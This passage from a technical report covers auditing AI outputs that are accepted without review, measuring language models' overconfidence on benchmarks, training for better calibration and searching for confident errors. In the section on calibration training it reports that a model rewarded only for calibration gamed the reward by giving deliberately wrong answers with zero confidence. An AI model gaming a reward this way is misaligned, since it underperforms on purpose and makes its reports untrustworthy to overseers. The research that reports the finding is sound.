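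### Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs

The operator with 8,000 accepted outputs can do something similar by having reviewers check a random sample of 200. A mean confidence of 0.98 implies about four errors, but the reviewers find 14.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 14 errors, because if the true error rate were 2%, fewer than one audit in 10,000 would find that many or more. The best estimate of the error rate is 14 out of 200, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.4% by Wilson's formula. Intervals computed this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated audits. Each audited output represents 40 accepted ones, so the 8,000 accepted outputs contain an estimated 560 errors.

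To get the overall accuracy, the operator weights each group's accuracy by its share of all outputs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write this estimator as

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j \hat\theta_j$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of outputs in confidence band $j$ and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy among the outputs that reviewers checked in that band. Here it gives 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.88.

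| | Taking the scores at face value | After the audit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among accepted outputs | 160 | 560 | 340 to 910 |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 88% | 84.5% to 90.2% |
| Share of all errors sent to review | 80% | 53% | 41% to 66% |

The threshold sends only about half of the system's errors to review. If reviewers fix the 640 they found in the low-confidence group, the finished data still contain about 560, three and a half times as many as the scores implied.

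Without the weights, the accuracy estimate would be 18 points too low. Reviewers have now checked 2,200 outputs and found 1,546 correct, which is 70%. That figure understates overall accuracy because low-confidence outputs make up over 90% of the reviewed outputs but only a fifth of the total.

The audit has barely changed the identification bounds. Nobody has reviewed the other 7,800 accepted outputs, so overall accuracy could logically still be anywhere from 15.5% to 93.5%. Choi and colleagues distinguish these bounds from a confidence interval, which depends on how the sample was drawn. Because the 200 audited outputs were drawn at random, finding only 14 errors would be very unlikely if, say, half of the accepted outputs were wrong. If a supervisor had picked the 200, or reviewers had looked for likely mistakes, the 14 errors would not support the estimate of 560 errors among all accepted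 outputs.

### From the audit to a corrected score

The operator can now use the reviewers' verdicts to correct the scores. Outputs with a mean confidence of 0.98 turned out to be 93% correct, and those with a mean confidence of 0.70 turned out to be 68% correct. A Platt map, which has a slope and an intercept on the log-odds scale, can pass through both points. The log-odds of the two scores are 3.892 and 0.847, and those of the two accuracies are 2.587 and 0.754, so

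$$a = \frac{2.587 - 0.754}{3.892 - 0.847} \approx 0.60, \qquad b = 0.754 - 0.602 \times 0.847 \approx 0.24.$$

A score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.595. The map turns this into 0.602 × 4.595 + 0.244 = 3.010, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953. So an output whose score implies a 1% chance of error has a nearly 5% chance of error.

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.68 |
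| 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 |

An operator who wants to auto-accept only outputs with a 98% chance of being right would have to raise the threshold to an original score of about 0.998.

This map is only an illustration. A line with two adjustable numbers passes through any two points, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the line has the right shape. An isotonic map would fit the same two points just as well, and the usual version would give 0.93 to every score from 0.98 upwards, including 0.99. The calculation also treats all 8,000 accepted outputs as if they had a score of 0.98, when their scores might range from 0.90 to 1.00. The corrected value for 0.99 should depend on whether the 14 errors are spread evenly over that range or concentrated at the top.

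The size of the audit adds further uncertainty. The same method turns 0.99 into 0.975 if the true error rate among accepted outputs is 4.2%, the low end of the interval, and into 0.913 if the rate is 11.4%, the high end.

In practice, an operator would fit the map to the individual scores and verdicts, then test it on labels from a fresh random sample, which should include accepted outputs. The test needs new labels because a map can look more accurate on the cases used to fit it than it is on others. With those labels, the operator can compare the squared error of the old and new scores, for instance with the betting rule of Dey and colleagues.

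If the system gives several answers to each question, the operator should count questions rather than answers, because answers to the same question often share the same mistake. If each question has eight answers that are always all right or all wrong, 200 labeled answers provide only as much evidence as 25 independent ones.

New labels can also show whether errors remain in some recognisable group. For each output, Dey and colleagues subtract the corrected score from the outcome (1 or 0). In their example of a model that confuses minutes with hours, this difference averages zero overall but −0.8 for the affected questions. Their test looks for such patterns by comparing similar outputs from different questions. In a simulation with two groups whose errors cancelled out at every score level, a test that accounted for the groups detected the problem, while a test based only on the score did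 not. The test can only find patterns in the features it uses, and a negative result does not prove that the remaining errors are small.

### How many clean reviews a low error rate takes

Many audits of high-confidence outputs will find no errors at all. Suppose reviewers check $n$ outputs and all are correct. If the true error rate is $u$, the chance of this happening is $(1-u)^n$. The upper 95% limit on the error rate is the value of $u$ for which that chance is 5%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives as

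$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the "rule of three" first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug safety specialists use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples larger than 30.

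| Reviews without an error | Upper 95% limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 150 reviews find no errors, they support the claim that at most 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 such reviews. Each extra nine in a confidence score, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of reviews needed by ten. These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers find no errors. A system with an error rate of exactly 2% has only a 5% chance of getting through 150 reviews without one, so an operator can expect to pass this test only if the true rate is well below 2%.

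A small sample with no errors found can establish little about the unreviewed outputs, as a recent example shows. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes a reference dataset built from 23 clinical trial protocols. For each item, GPT-5 compared three candidate annotations, one by a person and two by other models, and produced a final version with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and upheld 35. They also reviewed a random 24 of the remaining items and upheld all of them.

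Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that the dataset was about as accurate as one annotated entirely by hand by two people working independently. But finding no errors in 24 reviews is compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7%, close to the 12.5% found among the 40 least confident items. The sample is also too small to show that the more confident items were more reliable, because if confidence made no difference, all five errors would still fall among the 40 about 9% of the time. In the example of 10,000 outputs, where 7% of the accepted outputs are wrong, an audit of 24 accepted outputs would find no errors 18% of the time.

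The same arithmetic makes corrections for verification bias unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's scan example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have cancer. It would be 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also reanalysed a published study of a cervical cancer test, which had found no missed cancers and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed cancer would have reduced that figure to 70%.

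More reviews help only if they cover the right part of the score range. Cronin and Vickers simulated a study of 5,000 patients and verified either 10% or 60% of them. When they verified 60% but almost nobody with a low test result, 98% of the runs found no missed cases in the lowest fifth of results. The AUROC estimates also varied much more than when they verified only 10% spread fairly evenly.

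The rule of three also applies to subgroups, whose smaller samples give higher limits. If ten of 150 clean reviews were of outputs in Spanish, the upper limit on the error rate is 2% overall but 26% for Spanish. A clean review also means little if the reviewer would have missed the error, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero.

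### Dividing the sample by confidence

A confidence-stratified audit samples outputs at random within each confidence band and weights the results by the size of the band. Choi and colleagues tested this design on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with models that stated their own confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. Because the benchmark has an answer key, the researchers could reveal whether a few answers were correct, as if a reviewer had checked them, and compare the resulting estimate with the true accuracy. They simulated each audit 5,000 times.

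The estimates were right on average however the labels were divided among the bands, but they were more precise when each band got labels in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error was 2.46 percentage points under that division and 4.56 points when every band got the same number of labels.

Equal allocation did badly because most of the model's answers were in one or two bands. Suppose one of five bands contains 90% of the outputs, and 85% of those are correct. Equal allocation gives this band 40 of the 200 labels, and uncertainty about this band alone adds 5.1 points to the typical error. Proportional allocation gives it 180 labels, which reduces that to 2.4 points.

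A plain random sample of 200 answers, without bands, would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula. Equal allocation was therefore worse than ignoring the confidence scores. Proportional allocation was about as precise as a plain random sample of 250 answers.

The estimate does not require calibrated scores. The scores only sort outputs into bands, and reviewers estimate the accuracy of each band. If the accepted outputs in the worked example had scores of 0.60 instead of 0.98, and the others had 0.20 instead of 0.70, the two groups would contain the same outputs and the estimate would still be 88%. Even sorting the outputs alphabetically would give an unbiased estimate, though no more precise than one from a plain random sample.

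The gain in precision depends on how much the bands differ in accuracy. In a simple random sample of the 10,000 outputs, each label has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. The difference in accuracy between the two bands accounts for 0.01 of this. Proportional sampling removes that part, so the same precision requires about a tenth fewer labels. The 0.01 is the resolution term in the decomposition of the Brier score. The gain does not depend on the reliability term, which measures miscalibration.

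A better predictor of correctness can save much more reviewing. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by how likely a vision model was to classify them correctly. In some cases, sampling from these groups estimated accuracy ten times as efficiently as simple random sampling.

The most precise allocation, known as Neyman allocation, depends on each band's size and its mix of correct and incorrect outputs. A band that is nearly all correct needs fewer labels than an equally large one that is half wrong. The number of labels for a band is proportional to $\pi_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$. If the operator in the worked example had 200 labels for all 10,000 outputs, proportional allocation would put 160 of them in the high-confidence group, and Neyman allocation would put 137 of them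 there.

Neyman allocation requires knowing the accuracies that the audit is supposed to measure. Choi and colleagues' simulation took them from the answer key, and even then Neyman allocation reduced the typical error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points. An operator without an answer key could check about ten outputs per band to estimate the accuracies, then use those estimates to divide the remaining labels among the bands. Pooling the two rounds can bias the result, because the first round's results affect how many outputs the second round checks in each band. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the first-round outputs as known and using the second round to estimate the accuracy of the rest.

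For planning purposes, 738 labels allocated proportionally are enough to keep the estimate within five points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever the accuracies are. This guarantee is conservative, and larger errors were rarer in the simulations than it allows.

These allocations are designed to measure overall accuracy, so an operator worried about unseen errors may want a different one. In the worked example, reviewers already check every low-confidence output, so that group adds no sampling error, and all 200 audit labels can go to the accepted outputs. The overall accuracy of 88% then has a standard error of 1.4 points. But if 1,000 of the accepted outputs have scores above 0.999, a proportional audit would check only 25 of them. Even if all 25 were correct, the error rate in that band could be as high as 11%.

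## How language models' confidence compares with their accuracy on benchmarks

A benchmark has an answer key, so researchers can check every answer a model gives, including the confident ones that an operator would accept without review. They have used benchmarks to study how training changes a model's confidence, which questions make it overconfident, and whether further training can fix the overconfidence.

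### Before and after training on human feedback

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, partly by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. Early work, including a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, found that base models were generally well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse.

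Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison with a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability that each model gave to each option. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Gemma 3 4B changed the most, from 0.06 to 0.42, even though its accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. The chat format accounted for only about 0.03 of the average increase, and post-training for the rest. (These figures cover all four options, so they are not comparable with an ECE computed only on the answers a model chose.)

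One likely cause of language models' overconfidence is the reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human raters during training. According to a 2025 paper by Leng and colleagues, reward models often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct, which trains the language model to be overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each post-trained model a question with an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the ECE was 0.18 higher. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the difference in confidence was 11 points.

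The models had not chosen most of these answers, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn, so three out of four were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but when the options appeared as its own answers, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. The effect also appeared with open-ended questions, but not in every case. For Qwen3 30B on school arithmetic, the stated percentage differed by less than one point.

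This suggests that an easy fix is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. But this tends to lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it could make an underconfident model even more underconfident. Whether a model is underconfident depends partly on the questions it is asked.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points. (Weighting the paper's per-model results by the number of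 questions gives lower levels, 81% and 72%, but the same gap.)

The gap varied widely between question sets. These are averages over the 11 models:

| Question set | Questions used | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 |
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | 10.5 |
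| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | 25.5 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | 7.2 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | 16.8 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence, which produces underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones.

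How hard a question is depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o had a mean confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%. The later OpenAI model o3 had a slightly lower mean confidence, 82%, but an accuracy of 97%. These results cover only 86 of the 230 original puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form.

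In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the models judged prewritten answers, about half of them false, so accuracy was the same for every model. The prompt told each model that the answer was its own, which may have raised its confidence, given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, and o3's averaged 54%.

Comparing different question sets mixes difficulty with subject matter and format, so the researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They gave a model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US government life tables. For a guess $\hat y$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

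$$p = \sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Even the best possible guesses would be within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence was lower for harder questions, but the drop was only about half as large as it should have been.

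Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, they scored barely higher than the six ordinary chat models (54% against 53%), but their confidence was much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The researchers also measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty, where a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty.

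Part of this advantage may come from memorisation, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had another model check each response for signs that it drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Excluding every suspect response leaves fewer than 50 for each of these models. The two Claude reasoning models still have hundreds, with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.07, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 for the chat models. So memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the advantage on LifeEval. The advantage was much smaller on some other sets. Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.10 on BoolQ, compared with 0.12 for chat models, and 0.14 on SAT-EN, compared with 0.16.

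All 11 models date from before 2026, and GPT-5.2 is also older than the strongest models available in December 2026, so the nine-point gap is not a reliable estimate for current systems.

### Confident errors that do not go away

Rephrasing a question slightly and seeing whether the answer changes can help find confident errors without an answer key, but only if wrong answers are less stable than right ones. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, argues that some wrong answers are just as stable.

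A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a system's internal state is a number $z$, and at each step the system replaces it with $0.5z + 1$. The state settles at 2 whatever number it starts from. If any state above 0 produces the answer "yes" and the right answer is "no", the system always settles on the wrong answer, even though its state is stable and returns to 2 after small disturbances.

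Okutomi had GPT-4.1 mini answer 532 yes-or-no factual questions. It got 64% right, and on 21% of the questions it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Okutomi then took 40 of these confident errors and 40 confident correct answers, ran the same questions through three small open models with random noise added to the inputs, and measured how far each model's internal state moved. The movement was almost the same for both groups (e.g. 17.1 and 16.8 for Llama 3.1 8B), and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

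This is weak evidence about how common stable errors are, because GPT-4.1 mini made the errors and the small models might have answered some of those questions correctly. Nobody measured whether a model's own confident errors are as stable as its confident correct answers.

In the same study, Okutomi told GPT-4.1 mini to criticise its own answer and allowed it to abstain. Confident errors fell from 21% to 6% of the questions, but the model left 43% unanswered. The instruction helped in some of the 11 subject areas and hurt in others. Two measures based only on the model's confidence did not predict where it would help, with rank correlations of −0.07 and −0.04, whereas the original error rate, which requires labels, had a correlation of 0.85. Eleven areas are too few for precise estimates, but only the measures that used labels had correlations clearly above zero.

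### Training models to state better confidence

If post-training can make a model overconfident, different training might make it calibrated. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) treat confidence as a bet. A model answers a question and states a confidence $\hat p$, and a program checks the answer against a key. The reward is $\ln \hat p$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it is wrong, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed.

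The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Over many questions, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to state the confidence levels that earn higher rewards.

A language model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score as the reward, its accuracy on easy mathematics questions was below 0.1%, compared with 95% when they rewarded only correct answers.

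Adding one point for a correct answer solves the problem if the calibration penalty is not too large. Suppose the penalty is $k$ times the squared error. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right and honestly states it expects a reward of

$$p - k\,p(1-p),$$

while a deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns 0. With $k=1$ the honest reward is $p^2$, so an honest attempt always pays. With $k=2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model does better to give up on any question it would probably get wrong. In an experiment with questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 20% with $k=1$ and 10% with $k=2$.

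Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the answers first and training only the confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with the combined reward on factual questions, using $k=1$. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors with a confidence above 0.7, which the researchers classed as strong overconfidence, fell from 89% to 4%.

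Reinforcement learning can only adjust the confidence scores a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. A model that almost never gives a confidence of 0.3 has very little chance to learn when that score is right.

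Their remedy is to show the model examples with suitable confidence scores first. For each training question, they collected 50 responses from the model and checked them against the answer key. They set the target confidence for each response by averaging the share of the 50 that were correct with the response's own score, which was 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were correct, the correct ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then fine-tuned the model on responses spread evenly across the range of targets, but trained it to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

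### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly general-knowledge and reading questions. They also tested the betting reward, applying it after ordinary training for correctness. The average ECEs were:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 |
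| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| Correctness reward, then betting reward | 0.169 | 0.240 |
| Correctness plus squared-error reward | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| Supervised confidence targets | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| Supervised targets, then correctness plus squared-error reward | 0.086 | 0.182 |

All the methods that trained confidence reduced the ECE on subjects the model had not trained on, but the remaining ECE was always larger there than in mathematics. The betting reward carried over best in relative terms, roughly halving the ECE both in mathematics and on other subjects. The squared-error reward cut it by 58% in mathematics and 34% on other subjects. The best combination still left an ECE of 0.18 on other subjects, which is too high for an operator who wants to accept answers at 95% confidence without review.

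Better calibration did not always make confidence scores better at ranking answers. Training on supervised targets alone lowered the AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so the scores became less useful for deciding which answers to check. The hard-easy effect also persisted after training. The accuracy of the model trained with the squared-error reward dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

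The REHEARSE method is meant to give a model the benefit of feedback without training it. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model answer 50 TruthfulQA questions in a game that scored its confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 187. They then put a record of the game in front of every new question, along with an instruction to think step by step.

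Across four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini) and three other benchmarks, the average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the improvement came from telling the models to think step by step, which reduced the ECE to 0.166 without any feedback. The game record alone reduced it only to 0.279. Step-by-step reasoning also raised average accuracy from 64% to 78%, and a model that is right more often is less overconfident even if its confidence stays the same. For o3-mini, which already reasons before answering, the full method reduced the ECE only from 0.101 to 0.087.

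The researchers also tried a simpler scoring rule in which a right answer at confidence $c$ earns $c - \tfrac14$ and a wrong one loses the same amount. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it has the same flaw as the absolute-difference penalty, since the expected score is highest at maximum confidence whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Yet this rule worked almost as well, with an average difference in ECE of 0.011. The model's weights never change, so the record of right and wrong answers plausibly matters more than the incentive.

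Fang and colleagues say that their method needs no labelled calibration set, but its feedback comes from TruthfulQA's answer key. All the training methods depend on answer keys too. In *Rewarding Doubt*, an answer to a trivia question counts as correct if its words overlap enough with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues used a program to compare each mathematics answer with the known solution. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applied the betting reward to patients with one of four abdominal diseases and treated the diagnoses in a hospital dataset as correct. None of these methods requires a person to review the model's confident outputs, but someone must already have established the right answers. If a recorded diagnosis is wrong, the training rewards the model for being confident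 in it.

### From benchmark questions to a deployment population

Because of the hard-easy effect, the size and even the direction of the error in a model's confidence depend on the mix of cases, so an operator cannot simply subtract a benchmark's nine points of overconfidence from a live system's scores. On LifeEval, the 11 models were underconfident by 11.5 points with a 20-year margin and overconfident by 24.6 points with a one-year margin. If 10% of questions had the one-year margin and the rest had the 20-year margin, the same models would be underconfident by 8 points overall. If 60% had the one-year margin, they would be overconfident by 10 points. At about one third, the two errors would roughly cancel.

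Benchmarks also leave out awkward cases. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and replies their software could not read. They note that the answers to some of the public question sets were probably in the models' training data. An operator has to handle awkward cases too, and the answers to its cases are usually not on the internet.

New cases can also differ in kind from the ones a model learned from, even when the list of possible answers stays the same. An injury coder faces this when an unfamiliar type of accident falls under an existing code. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied the problem with image classifiers. They trained models to recognise broad categories such as "dog" from some subtypes, then tested them on subtypes that the models had never seen. The figures for ResNet-50, or the smaller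 ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, were:

| Image set | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91% → 61% | 93% → 82% | 0.03 → 0.22 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89% → 57% | 93% → 84% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| BREEDS, objects | 84% → 45% | 88% → 72% | 0.04 → 0.27 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 76% → 64% | 87% → 83% | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories | 85% → 45% | 91% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.34 |

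On ImageNet, the model was almost perfectly calibrated on familiar subtypes but overconfident by more than 20 points on new ones, which a test limited to familiar subtypes would have missed. Its scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on every set except iNaturalist.

Su and colleagues also blurred or otherwise degraded pictures of familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen as much as it had on new subtypes. Confidence dropped by an average of 17.3 points on the degraded pictures, compared with 9.9 points on new subtypes. A drop in average confidence can warn an operator about bad images, but it is a weaker warning about clear pictures of something unfamiliar.

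These were image classifiers, mostly trained from scratch, so the numbers do not transfer to language models, which train on far more varied data. Starting from a pretrained network and recalibrating on familiar subtypes each reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. Standard scores for detecting unusual inputs flagged the new subtypes only weakly, so an operator relying on them could miss most of the affected cases until someone labelled a sample.

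## Experiments in finding errors the model is sure about

A random audit estimates how often high-confidence outputs are wrong, but it may not find any errors if they are rare. Researchers have therefore tried to search for these errors, either by paying people to find them or by having an algorithm choose which outputs a person should check. Much of this literature calls them "unknown unknowns" because the model's confidence scores give no reason to review them.

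### Beat the Machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. When such a classifier labels a hateful page harmless, the company running it usually never finds out.

Finding one of these mistakes by chance takes a lot of checking. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier would miss about one of them. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless pages, leaving about 19,000 that it passed as harmless. Checking only those barely narrows the search, and an audit of 200 of them would have about a 1% chance of including the missed page. Yet if the classifier filtered a billion pages, it would miss about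 50,000 hateful ones.

The researchers instead recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for pages the classifier got wrong. The first version of the task paid one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier had misjudged. Trusted reviewers decided what each page contained. Their reviews took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

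The second version showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. They then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, which were much easier to find than missed hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the task in two, so workers looking for missed hate speech could no longer earn money from harmless pages.

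The final version also tied the payment to the classifier's confidence. People earned the full 50 cents for finding a mistake the classifier made with nearly 100% confidence, and less for one made at 75%. They earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right with low confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a standard quality check, which divides the confidence range into equal bands and samples the same number of pages from each. The classifier misclassified 16% of the sampled pages and just over 25% of the workers' submissions for adult content, and 9% and 27% for hate speech. Workers could see how the classifier labeled a page before submitting it, so they probably tried and dropped many pages that these percentages leave out. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much effort each error took to find.

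A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the banded sample were near misses. The errors that workers found also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of them did well on the rest, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated. That model did badly on the errors from the banded sample, and a model trained on the banded sample's errors did badly on those the workers found, so the two methods found different problems.

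Others have since run open contests to find such errors. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that drew 13,000 submissions of images meant to fool leading image classifiers.

### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

In *Beat the Machine*, people have to think of cases where the classifier might fail. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) instead uses an algorithm to select likely failures from outputs the model has already produced, so a person only has to label the selected outputs.

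For example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to classify by colour and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. If it gets one white dog wrong, it will probably get others wrong too. The algorithm therefore groups outputs with similar features and similar confidence, and directs more checks to the groups where errors turn up.

It also has to keep trying the other groups in case they are worse. Choosing between a group that has paid off and one that is barely explored is known as a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In simplified form, the algorithm gives each group $i$ the score

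$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

and makes its next check in the group with the highest score. Here $\bar u_i$ is the average payoff per check in that group (1 for an error and 0 otherwise, minus a small charge for the reviewer's time), $N_i$ is the number of checks made there, and $N$ is the number made in all groups. The second term is a bonus for groups with few checks. The full rule also gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of unchecked outputs.

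Suppose ten checks in group A have found four errors and two checks in group B have found none. Without the charge, A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next check goes to B. If the next three checks in B also find no errors, the algorithm returns to A.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three collections of text and one of cat and dog photographs. They deliberately created blind spots for three of the four by removing certain cases from the training data. For the fourth, they trained the model on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. They searched outputs with confidence above 0.65 and had a budget to check 20% of them.

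The method scored higher than checking at random, checking the least confident outputs first, or checking those least like the training data. On the photographs, it repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training set lacked, and less often checked white cats, which the training set included. But the researchers had built most of these blind spots to have a clear pattern. They acknowledge that no algorithm can do better than blind search if errors are scattered at random or if the available features do not distinguish them.

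Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this method earns as much for another white dog as for the first error of a new kind. When they ran its best policy on cat and dog photographs, most of the first five errors were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. They proposed a reward for covering as many different kinds of output as possible:

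$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

The sum runs over all candidate outputs $x$, each with confidence $c_x$. $S$ is the set of errors found so far, and $\text{sim}(x,q)$ measures the similarity between $x$ and a known error $q$ from 0 to 1, so an output counts more the closer it is to the nearest known error.

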